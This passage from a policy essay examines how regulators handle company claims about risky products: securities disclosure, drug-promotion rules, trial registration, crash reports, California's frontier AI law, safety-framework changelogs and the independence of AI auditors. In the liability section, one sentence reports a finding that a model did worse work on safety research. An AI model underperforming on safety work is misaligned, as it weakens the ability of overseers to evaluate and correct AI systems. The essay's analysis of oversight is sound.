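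Anthropic wrote its prospectus under these stricter rules. It includes 90 pages on risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic had been warning of catastrophe for years, so the law probably explains the length of that section better than the warnings themselves. Investors who read all 90 pages may also struggle to tell which risks the company considers likely.

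By late 2026 the SEC was moving towards lighter rules. In September 2025 it said it would no longer delay a share offering because the company required investors to settle disputes in private arbitration. If many companies adopt that requirement, shareholders will find it harder to bring class actions, which are now the largest financial threat to a firm that exaggerates. In May 2026 the SEC also proposed reducing what most public companies have to disclose.

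### Forbidding claims until there is proof

Drug companies face a much stricter rule on claims about unfinished products. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 312.7, a company may not promote a drug that is still under investigation as safe or effective for the use it is testing, or sell the drug commercially before approval. It may still publish its findings and discuss them with scientists and the press. A similar rule for cars would have let Tesla publish test results in 2016 but not sell Full Self-Driving.

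Nobody has a good measure of how much the rule changes what companies say. It bans them from saying that a drug works but doesn't require them to announce the regulator's doubts. The rejected applicants in Lurie's study were all subject to the rule, yet their press releases disclosed only 14% of the FDA's reasons for rejection.

The rule also depends on regulatory approval, which most software never receives. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use after trials with a stated goal, and that approval sets when the company may start to advertise. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses and no regulator to approve them. Delay would also cost an AI developer more. If a model stays competitive for six months and outside tests take six weeks, waiting for the results would use up about a quarter of the model's commercial life.

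Restricting who can use a term could work for narrow claims that already depend on an official decision. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve terms such as "self-driving" for vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves, and makes it an offence to use those terms to market other vehicles. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in 2027. Under this approach, a regulator doesn't have to judge every advertisement. Companies selling other vehicles can still describe what their driver assistance does, as long as they don't use a reserved term that makes buyers think they can stop watching the road.

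An American version would have to survive a free-speech challenge. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted an approved drug for an unapproved use, partly because prosecutors had treated the speech itself as the crime. The government has more freedom to ban misleading advertising than truthful advertising, so a rule against one misleading term would be easier to defend than a ban on all claims made before testing.

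### Records that show what a company left out

A medical researcher who measures many outcomes can usually find one that looks good. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of ten unrelated measures, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one. Registration prevents the researcher from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. The researcher records it in a public database before the trial, and readers can later compare the entry with the published article.

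Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after trial registration had begun, only two (8%) did. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success about as often as in the earlier trials.

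Registration probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because ordinary care also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better. But the share of trials that used a placebo didn't change, and trials with an industry co-sponsor were no more likely to succeed than the rest. The trials were publicly funded, so the study also suggests that researchers exaggerate even without a product to sell, and that a rule against choosing results afterwards helps whatever the motive.

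Requiring people to register a trial is easier than getting them to report the result. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that had to post results on the American registry under a 2007 law. Only 41% did so within the one-year deadline, though companies complied more often than universities and other sponsors. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not collected any.

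An AI developer could register a list of benchmarks before training a model and then publish every score. This would prevent the selective reporting that makes launch announcements hard to compare. But a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon without anyone outside noticing, and register only the tests the model has already passed. Drug trials are harder to hide because they need hospitals, patients and ethics committees. Registration would work better if an outside body held the questions and logged every attempt.

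Regulators can demand crash reports on products already in use. In 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or Level 2 driver assistance, including those in which the system had been on in the 30 seconds before the crash. It loosened some of the requirements in 2025. The reports let outsiders count serious crashes that a company would never mention in an advertisement. But companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports alone. Tesla has also kept its written descriptions of crashes confidential.

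Crash counts can favour companies that know less about their cars' crashes. Suppose two carmakers' systems are each involved in 100 crashes. If one carmaker receives data from every car and reports all 100, while the other learns of only 20, the second will look five times safer. Companies also write the reports themselves, which gives them some control over the record. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report that left out its car dragging a pedestrian. Police, hospitals and insurers could help check these reports because they have no reason to protect the carmaker.

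### What AI developers must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

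Developers covered by the Act also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The Act defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The ban applies to exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance. California's attorney general could sue a company if there were evidence that it had invented a danger to advertise its model's power.

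Such a case would be hard to win, because the Act excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The ban also doesn't cover everyday capability claims, so a developer that inflated a coding score would answer to the FTC, its customers or its investors instead.

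The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its rules on the most capable models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Code requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Most leading developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

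Smaller models fall below both thresholds, and their users don't seem to demand much information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Only three-quarters had specific safety fields, and many relied on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests. A model's number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its documentation covered safety and related subjects, as measured by counting keywords. That is a crude measure of quality, but the result gives little support to the idea that popularity makes developers more open.

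### A duty to list changes

A company that can't lawfully misstate its compliance with its safety framework can loosen the framework instead. California allows this if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the European Code must keep a changelog of how and why their framework changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A developer could satisfy either duty by writing that it had "refined" its safeguards, without identifying any promise it had dropped.

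California's law hasn't visibly made revisions clearer. By Zhu's strict standard, companies left 60% of important changes unidentified in three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that companies got worse at identifying changes. Companies also replaced nine other documents without giving them new version numbers. Two of those replacements contained important changes, which a reader could have found only by keeping an old copy.

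The list of changes that Zhu wants the law to require would also show whether each commitment became stricter or looser. Longer explanations don't seem to be an adequate substitute. Microsoft published six items to explain 21 important changes and left 86% of them unidentified, while OpenAI published 12 items for 42 changes and left 57% unidentified. Anthropic's marked-up copy of one revision showed all five important changes, including two that its written summaries had missed.

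Publishing a marked-up copy of each update would take little work, because the company already has both versions. It would also help auditors, who might otherwise check a company against its newest promises without realising that the old ones were stricter. But one serious change can be hard to spot among hundreds of corrected commas, so the company would still need to point out the changes that matter. The EU's AI Office could test compliance now, since it receives the updates and could compare them itself.

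### Who pays the auditor

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They promised internal controls, outside assessments and oversight by a board committee. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish. The promises are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but according to Duball, the government announced no means of enforcing them.

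A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to make an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might agree to examine only a few safeguards, or approve controls it had helped to design. Customers could then mistake a narrow report for approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does have these gaps.

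Competition among auditors can make this worse. Suppose one auditor would find serious faults at six companies in ten and another at one in ten, and both charge the same. A company that wants a clean report will hire the second. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut this way. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

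There is unusually good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on 473 of these plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

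The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. But the experiment shows that auditors who depend on their clients can produce seriously false reports, and that a regulator can fix the problem without replacing the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry-wide levy, but recommend none of these until there is more research. Even a small levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at July 2026 rates would raise about $100 million a year. That is more than the £66 million a year Britain spends on its AI Security Institute, one of the largest organisations testing these models.

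A company can influence its auditor through access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need developers' cooperation to test future models, which may discourage them from publishing harsh findings. Evaluators usually have a few weeks at most to test a model, and confidential contracts determine what they may see and publish. The paper's many co-authors include staff of evaluation organisations, who would benefit from more demand for audits but also know these obstacles first-hand.

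Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, after it investigated a security incident at OpenAI. METR says it takes no money from leading developers, but a lead investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. Government testers face pressure too. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, was recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

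Even a fully independent auditor needs a specific claim to check. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers' promises about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. An auditor can confirm that a company tested a model for ten days before release, but not that its safeguards are "robust". Regulators could require companies to make their claims specific enough to check before the audit begins.

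### Would liability make companies say less?

The strongest objection to these rules is that a company can avoid false statements by saying less. Upstart would have faced less legal risk if it had only called its model magical. Developers could also become reluctant to admit faults. OpenAI was not obliged to publish its finding that a model did worse work on safety research, and it may be less willing to disclose such a finding again if the admission is likely to be cited in a lawsuit.

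The safe harbour suddenly reduced the legal risk of making forecasts, which makes it a natural test of how that risk affects what companies disclose. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform*, studied 523 computer and drug companies. In the year after the law passed, more of them issued forecasts of sales and profits, and the increase was larger at companies that had been most at risk of lawsuits. The forecasts didn't become noticeably less accurate, which suggests that fear of being sued had been suppressing useful information.

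Those were forecasts of results that investors would see within months, so a manager who exaggerated would soon look foolish. The same protection is riskier for a promise about self-driving cars, which may take a decade to prove false. Little would be lost if companies stopped making boasts that nobody can check.

Regulators can also discourage silence by requiring companies to publish their crashes or changes to their safety frameworks, so that they can't escape liability by saying nothing. Investors already sue over omissions. Bloomberg Government describes a suit accusing Reddit of hiding how much traffic it was losing to Google's AI summaries. To encourage voluntary admissions, a regulator could reduce penalties for companies that report a fault before anyone else finds it and keep full penalties for those that hide one.

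Forecasts need a different solution, because companies would make only timid ones if every miss were punished. Lawmakers could limit the safe harbour to forecasts that include a date, a measurable result and a probability, and whose outcomes the company reports. A chief executive who gave a 70% chance of success and failed would not be punished for that single miss.

A pattern of missed forecasts would be stronger evidence than a single miss. If a company gave each of 20 unrelated forecasts a 70% chance of coming true, and those estimates were honest and well judged, about 14 should come true. The chance of eight or fewer coming true is about 0.5%. After a result that poor, a regulator could withdraw the protection for the company's forecasts without having to prove whether the company was dishonest or sincerely overconfident. Forecasts about the same technology tend to fail together, so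 a fair test would need more than 20 forecasts or a wide range of subjects.
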